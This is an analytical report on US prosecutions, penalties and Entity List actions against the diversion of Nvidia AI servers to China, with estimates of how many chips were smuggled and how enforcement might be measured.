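A complaint is an investigator's sworn accusation, and an indictment is an accusation approved by a grand jury. Both require only probable cause. A guilty plea becomes a conviction once a court accepts it. No jury verdict had been publicly reported in any of these four cases by 8 December 2026.

| Case | Value | Route described by prosecutors | Main charges | Stage reached |
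| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geng and Yang, California, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Export violation | Charged; no outcome publicly reported |
| Hao Global, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Smuggling and unlawful exports | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro employees and associates, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, some of them diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Conspiracy to violate export law, smuggle and defraud the US | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two fugitives |
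| Earthmade Computer, California, October 2026 | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Export conspiracy, smuggling and money-laundering conspiracy | Owner arrested and indicted |

In August 2025, a federal complaint against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, brought one felony charge under the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). According to the complaint, an invoice for more than $28 million named a customer in Singapore. A US export officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived and found no such company at the address.

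#### The Texas pleas

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and prosecutors in Houston announced the case on 8 December. Hsu and the company admitted taking part in a scheme to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips using false paperwork. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China to the company. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison.

The prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with conspiracy. Hsu's plea doesn't prove the case against either of them.

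On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. This was awkward for prosecutors, who had just described the same chips as a threat to national security. A defence lawyer could use his statement to argue for a shorter sentence, but it isn't a legal defence, because the earlier exports had no licence.

#### Super Micro

The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company says it is not a defendant, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

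The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an unnamed Southeast Asian buyer that ordered about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. The servers often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which allegedly sent many of them on to China.

Prosecutors have put a value on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth went to China. Headlines often give the value of the diverted servers as $2.5 billion, but that is the value of everything the company bought.

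Prosecutors also accuse the group of setting out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Super Micro's auditors, and later using some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. If the footage shows this, it would be strong evidence of wilfulness, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for putting serial numbers on fake servers.

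Prosecutors present Super Micro's compliance team as a victim of the deception. That doesn't automatically protect the company, because under US law a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Liaw was both a senior salesman and a director, which makes it harder than usual to separate the company from its employees.

Liaw and Sun initially pleaded not guilty, and the judge set a trial for 2 November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Holloway's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case* (2026) reported the contractor's guilty plea in October. In December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes Liaw as awaiting trial, Chang as at large and Shao as a fugitive.

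CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports charges against two US citizens and a Hong Kong national in a separate 2026 case involving a route through Thailand. The three allegedly began conspiring in mid-2023 to get servers from a California company.

#### Earthmade Computer

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, Earthmade's owner, on 1 October 2026. Documents for shipments in 2023 and 2024 allegedly named false users and destinations (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to the indictment.

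In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), an FBI official accuses Lui of selling to the Chinese government. Prosecutors don't need to prove that to win the export case, because the servers allegedly needed a licence for any Chinese buyer.

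Geng, Yang, Hsu, Liaw, Sun and Lui were all in the United States when the authorities charged or arrested them. Chang and Shao were abroad, and neither has appeared in court. American prosecutors have so far had the most success against people who buy or sell servers at the US end of the route.

### A civil penalty for Applied Materials

The Applied Materials settlement of February 2026 is a useful comparison because the shipments did not depend on hiding the buyer. In 2021 and 2022 the toolmaker sent ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, from Massachusetts to its subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary finished the machines and shipped them to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

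SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020. BIS counted 56 unlicensed shipments of machines to the company, worth an average of $2.25 million each. The machines were still subject to US export controls even though they were finished in Korea.

Besides paying the $252 million penalty, the company agreed to have its export compliance audited. It said the Justice Department had closed a related investigation without taking action. There is no public sign that South Korea treated the shipments as an offence either.

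A multinational may pay a fine where the owner of a small reseller risks prison, because it is much harder to convict a company of wilful conduct if it ships to its real customer under a mistaken view of the law than if it invents a customer. A fine of twice the value of the sales is also a serious penalty, even for a large company, so the difference may be less unfair than it looks.

### Megaspeed

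Megaspeed's business raises several legal questions at once. The company split from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023, moved to Singapore and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Bloomberg estimated from trade records that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

Whether the company broke US export rules depends partly on who owned it and whether any chips physically went to China. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, it needed a US licence to buy the chips, even for a data centre in Malaysia. Renting capacity to Chinese customers, which attracted much of the attention, was generally lawful under those rules until November 2026.

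Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

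In October 2025, four months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia told *The New York Times* that it had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted its products. The statement is consistent with the halt in sales, since a supplier can stop selling as a precaution. But the halt was important information, and investors and other suppliers who heard only the reassurance would not have known about it.

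#### The November 2026 listing

BIS filed the Entity List notice on 23 November 2026. It places the seven companies in three countries:

| Company | Country in the notice |
| --- | --- |
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia |
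| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand |

Malaysia recognises only two of the three companies that the US Entity List places there, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The third is probably PT Megaspeed International, because "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. This is a reason for sellers to screen by name as well as by country.

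Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, although the notice does not name a parent company. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and has promised to use all legal avenues to protect its reputation.

All seven now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume denial. Their unlisted subsidiaries do not automatically face the same restriction, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the 50 percent rule until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it will cover companies that Apex owns, but not Apex's parent.

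The listing came seventeen months after Nvidia's own ban, so it probably changed little about Nvidia's direct sales. But it bound every other supplier, including sellers of spare parts and second-hand servers. It didn't take away any chips Megaspeed already had.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say which chips had gone where. Acting on risk lets BIS list a company before a trial, when it might still prevent further shipments. But a wrongly listed company loses suppliers immediately and then has to argue against evidence it may never see.

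#### The December indictment and the responses

Two weeks later, prosecutors made the much more specific accusation that Shao, Liaw and Chang had conspired to divert servers, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

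Shao allegedly used companies he owned to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and buyers in China. According to the Justice Department, one of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. If a trader in Singapore or Malaysia knew about that connection, the sale might also fall under local controls on weapons of mass destruction.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The company also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

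Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said investigations were continuing and that the country did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit". Malaysia opened its own investigation and told data centres not to deal with the listed companies.

### A crime in one country and lawful in another

Much of the delay in these investigations comes from differences between the laws of the countries along the route. For example, a trader in Kuala Lumpur might buy ten servers with Nvidia B300 chips from a Californian supplier in December 2026 and send them to an online retailer in Hangzhou without a US licence. The retailer has no known weapons connection, and the servers are too slow at 64-bit arithmetic to be on Malaysia's general list of strategic goods.

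| What the trader does | United States | Malaysia | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promises the supplier that the servers will stay in Malaysia, while planning to resell them | Crime if part of a wilful plan to evade the licence rules | Possibly cheating | No export offence |
| Sends them to Hangzhou and declares them truthfully | Violation, and a crime if wilful | No export offence on the directive's text | Lawful if the importer follows customs rules |
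| Describes the servers falsely to Malaysian customs | Evidence of wilfulness | Customs offence | Depends on what the importer declares |

The act in the middle row matters most to the United States, but Malaysian prosecutors would find it the hardest to charge without a link to weapons.

The rules that apply to a shipment can depend on when it took place as well as where. Earthmade's alleged shipments through Malaysia took place before the July 2025 chip directive, so nobody could have breached its notice requirement. An investigator would have to look at Malaysia's older controls or at false customs declarations.

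### Getting a suspect to court

Extradition is the formal handover of a suspect from one country to another. Many treaties require dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The two offences don't need the same name, so prosecutors can improve their chances by emphasising that the suspect lied to the supplier rather than that the suspect had no US licence.

| Where the suspect is | Extradition arrangement with the United States |
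| --- | --- |
| Malaysia | 1995 treaty that requires dual criminality |
| Singapore | 1931 treaty with a list of offences, which includes obtaining goods by false pretences but not export violations |
| Taiwan | No treaty |
| Hong Kong | Agreement suspended since 2020 |
| Mainland China | No treaty |
| Indonesia | No treaty |

The best-known dispute over dual criminality involved Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. Canadian police arrested her in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions that Canada didn't have. In May 2020 a Canadian judge ruled against her because deceiving a bank could be fraud in both countries.

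After Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou at the United States' request, she remained in Vancouver until September 2021, when she reached an agreement with US prosecutors and went home. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them when she left. A Southeast Asian government that receives a similar request about a Chinese chip trader will remember what happened to Canada.

The case against Huawei itself took longer still. In November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted the company and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but acquitted Huawei of racketeering and obstruction. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that the company plans to appeal.

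When no extradition treaty exists, prosecutors can wait for a suspect to travel. Agents arrested Sun, a Taiwanese citizen, while he was in California. Local authorities can also bring their own charges, as Singapore did in its fraud case, which avoids extradition. The disadvantage for Washington is that a local court may never examine whether shipping the servers broke US export rules.

### Evidence and secrecy

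Investigators in different countries can exchange tips quickly, but a tip often can't be used at trial. To present foreign bank records or warehouse logs to an American jury, prosecutors usually make a formal request under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The other government may check for dual criminality again, get a court order and collect the records in a form an American court will accept.

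In the Earthmade case, for example, the statement to a Malaysian official could be valuable to prosecutors, but they may need Malaysia's help to prove who made it and to produce a witness.

Some of the most useful evidence is in China, where a 2018 law bars companies and individuals from giving it to foreign criminal investigators without government approval. A warehouse manager in Shenzhen who emailed American agents a list of serial numbers could therefore be breaking Chinese law. Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States in 2020, which closed a formal route for obtaining records there.

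Besides being reluctant to reveal intelligence sources, American officials cannot share all the information they have. Federal rules restrict the disclosure of grand jury proceedings, and prosecutors often keep an indictment sealed until they have tried to make an arrest.

Prosecutors generally have five years from the offence to bring a charge, or five years from the last act in the case of a conspiracy. For an illegal shipment in October 2023, the deadline would normally be October 2028. A court can suspend this period for up to three years while a foreign government answers a request for evidence, so a slow reply need not end a case. By the time the reply arrives, however, the servers may be obsolete and the reseller may have closed.

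## Estimating how many chips are diverted

Court cases cover only the shipments that somebody noticed, so the rest have to be estimated. The most widely used estimate is that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner repeats it without naming its author. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

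Chip counts are hard to compare because newer chips are much faster, so most researchers convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by that of an H100. On the TPP figures given earlier, a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were diverted through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

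Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route and blended the results.

At the export end, Epoch AI listed every diversion alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up 89% of the computing power, and both estimates are uncertain. Prosecutors have valued only a few weeks of the alleged Super Micro shipments to China, while Epoch AI assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion overall. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The Megaspeed estimate comes from this gap, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of the missing 50,000 having gone to China. Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty, accounts for 1,776 chips.

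Epoch AI then scaled the list up for smuggling that nobody detected:

Total smuggled = credible allegations ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose the allegations that hold up come to 150,000 H100e. The answer then depends almost entirely on the detection rate:

| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 |

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although one of its footnotes puts the top of the range at 60%. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

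Epoch AI also made an estimate from sales in China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists can find these sellers because reselling the chips is not illegal in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The median estimate is about 530,000 H100 equivalents based on export-side evidence and about 700,000 based on evidence from the Chinese side. Several of the same cases appear in both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

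### Earlier estimates

In late 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought chip smuggling was still fairly small and expected it to grow. It later changed its assessment. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling. It estimates that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

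Part of the evidence came from online listings. Sellers who gave stock figures claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS itself called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Two sellers can advertise the same chips, and a seller can advertise chips it only hopes to get.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 452,000 H100e. This figure measures computing power, unlike the similar figure of 450,000 chips. ChinaTalk took CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each as an H100, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025. Epoch AI, which allows for the older A100s in CNAS's total, converts the same 140,000 chips to about 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, in response to the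 Super Micro indictment.

These three estimates don't amount to independent confirmation. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

### What trade and sales records show

Customs data come closer to an independent check. A smuggler has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because a missing US licence doesn't matter there. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

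The missing $3.2 billion is "consistent with" smuggling, as the title puts it, but the data can't show much more than that. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent next. A Malaysian-built server sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Customs codes also group AI servers with ordinary ones. Still, false export declarations are an obvious possible explanation for a gap this large.

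Export surges are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan shipped $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Some of those computers may have gone on to China, but companies were also equipping new Malaysian data centres and buying ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Company accounts can be a misleading guide to where chips go, and Singapore is the standard example. According to the government figures given earlier, Nvidia recorded $22 of every $100 in sales under companies with operations in Singapore, but only $1 worth of goods arrived there. An analyst who treated billing location as destination would estimate Singapore's imports at 22 times their actual value. Most of the other $21 may have been for goods that went directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in America or Europe and were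 invoiced to a regional head office. The $1 worth of goods that did arrive isn't evidence of diversion either, since Singapore has its own data centres.

Press estimates usually give a dollar value. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* covered roughly three months to July 2025, and Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips. C4ADS (2026), which counted only chips named in documents, reported much lower values. It found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million. C4ADS expects the true volume to be much larger.

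| Source | Period | Original figure | Approximate H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 103,000–140,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Mostly 2024–25 | 452,000 H100e | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 chips | 663,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | $3.2 billion gap | 140,000–180,000 |
| Financial Times | About three months of 2025 | $1 billion | 44,000 |
| C4ADS, shipments only | 2023–25 | $13.4 million | Several hundred |

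The Juniewicz conversion assumes the whole gap consists of AI servers, with the same prices and chip mix that Epoch AI uses for the Financial Times and Super Micro figures. The rows overlap, so adding them would count many chips twice.

### Smuggled chips, chips owned abroad and rented chips

Smuggling is only one way for Chinese companies to get computing power, and by ChinaTalk's count it isn't the biggest.

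| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk's median (H100e) | Main US controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally for use in China | 460,000 | Licences for sales to China |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | The same licences, plus criminal law |
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | Limits on chipmaking tools and foundries |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | Headquarters test; since November 2026, the end-use control on rented computing |

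The total is about 2.8 million H100e, or roughly a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Smuggled chips make up 16% of the total. If Epoch AI's 660,000 replaces ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips and the remote chips are left out, the smuggled share of computing power inside China rises to about a third. Under either estimate, smuggled chips make up around 2% to 3% of the world total.

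The comparison with legal sales depends on the unit. Nvidia legally sold China about 1.5 million H20s, a chip it designed to stay under the US limits, but these count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Fewer than 100,000 smuggled B200s would match that total. The H20 has unusually fast memory, however, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

ChinaTalk's remote category covers both clusters that Chinese companies built abroad and capacity they rent from others, and no reliable public figures separate the two. The law treats them differently. A Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, could have bought 1,000 H100s in early 2023 without a US licence, because the headquarters test began that November. The same sale without a licence in 2024 would have broken US rules, even if the chips never left Malaysia. The chips would belong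 in an estimate of smuggling only if the subsidiary then moved them to Shenzhen. Epoch AI leaves out chips that stay abroad, whoever uses them.

Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so the remote category is probably still growing. Long-distance data delays seem less likely to stop remote users from training large models than ChinaTalk suggests, because the traffic that needs to be fast runs between chips in the same building, and training data can be flown in. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home.

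Evidence that a Chinese model used restricted chips doesn't show that anyone smuggled them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell hardware in the models, but a model trained on Blackwells in a rented Johor data centre could presumably carry the same traces.

### Doubts about the estimates

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling happened at all. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that the company's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. But smugglers can use air freight, and an eight-chip server weighs about as much as two adults.

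Huang has since changed his account. According to *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026), he told House investigators under oath on 1 December 2026 that some chips had gone to China, but apparently gave little detail. Two days later he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (The Hitavada, 2026) adds that he had no evidence of smuggling by a company tied to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Megaspeed is the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list, so an investigation that cleared it would lower the estimate noticeably.

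The debate is now about scale, where sceptics have stronger arguments. Most of the evidence is allegations that no court has tested. Tavenner quotes Jacob Feldgoise of CSET as treating the known schemes as a minimum, but Epoch AI is more careful and says its list is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100 equivalents, which is slightly stronger than its own estimate supports, because a 90% range that starts at 290,000 leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below that.

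It is also uncertain how useful smuggled chips are. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them, and that it isn't clear how well other engineers can repair one. All of these totals still count chips that have burned out.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that offers an outside check on these estimates. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations. ChinaTalk estimates that legal and domestic chips provide the equivalent of 1.36 million H100s, which would leave about 240,000 for smuggled chips. That would be below every median given above for 2024 and 2025 together, though within ChinaTalk's range. But officials may not count grey-market chips, and the result would be very different if the speech meant 8-bit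 operations. The check is therefore little more than a reason to take the lower half of the ranges seriously.

### The enforcement budget

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which funds fewer than 600 staff to license and police every kind of dual-use export. That budget is smaller than the $252 million penalty BIS imposed on Applied Materials, though the agency doesn't keep its fines. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027.

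The Super Micro servers cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 would be worth around $8.8 billion, or 37 times the 2026 budget. The low end of Epoch AI's range, 110,000 chips, would be worth $3.4 billion.

Avellar and Grunewald judge that $450 million would still not close the gap, partly because BIS works with outdated technology. Some of any increase will also go to reviewing the new licence applications that result from the November 2026 rule.

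Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan do not appear to publish separate budgets for policing strategic exports. Total customs spending would be a poor substitute because it also covers collecting duties and looking for drugs.

### How to tell whether enforcement is working

Counting prosecutions is tempting because the numbers are public. The trouble is that more cases can mean either more smuggling or better detection:

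Chips detected = chips smuggled × share detected

The number of smuggled chips that investigators find can rise even if smuggling doesn't. Suppose they find 50,000 chips one year and 100,000 the next. If they found a quarter of all smuggled chips in both years, the total number smuggled doubled from 200,000 to 400,000. If they found a quarter in the first year and half in the second, the total stayed at 200,000.

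Prosecutions also come late. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators reconstructed the known diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. The 2026 indictments mostly concern servers that moved between 2023 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about whether this year's controls are working.

Seizures are more timely, but still small. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a consignment declared as electric components. At the H200 price used earlier, the shipment amounts to about 40 servers, and its value equals 0.4% of the trade gap that Juniewicz found for the previous two years.

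Prices in China may be a better guide, because a smuggler who faces more risk will charge more:

Premium = (price in China ÷ ordinary price) − 1

Epoch AI lists one broker whose servers cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for more than $103 million, a premium of at least 106%. Another broker's servers cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. These deals are too few to show a trend. Premiums can also rise for reasons unrelated to enforcement, as they may have in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20 and buyers lost their legal alternative. Even so, enforcement had evidently not made restricted chips scarce, since the *Financial Times* found sellers advertising them openly that summer, and one distributor said, "There's no shortage."

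Enforcement that delays shipments can be worthwhile even if every chip eventually arrives. A Chinese developer who waits an extra year for B200s gets them when American competitors are already installing Rubin chips. Nobody publishes delivery times for smuggled servers, though investigators could collect them from seized messages and invoices.

China's total supply of advanced chips is the measure closest to what the policy is meant to affect, but it also depends on legal sales and production in Chinese factories. If BIS approves large H200 orders, smuggling could fall sharply while China's computing power grows. An enforcement officer would see that as a success, though the people who wrote the controls might not.

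These estimates lack a detection rate, part of which BIS could measure with random inspections. At present it mostly visits sites that already look suspicious, so BIS learns little about the others. If it randomly selected 200 licensed sites and found chips missing without explanation at ten of them, the rate among all licensed sites would probably be between 3% and 9%. The licences and reports required by the November rule will give BIS a much better list of sites to sample in the five countries the rule added. The method would miss shell companies that never applied for a licence, and BIS would have to count refused visits as failed inspections to keep the worst sites from dropping out of the sample.
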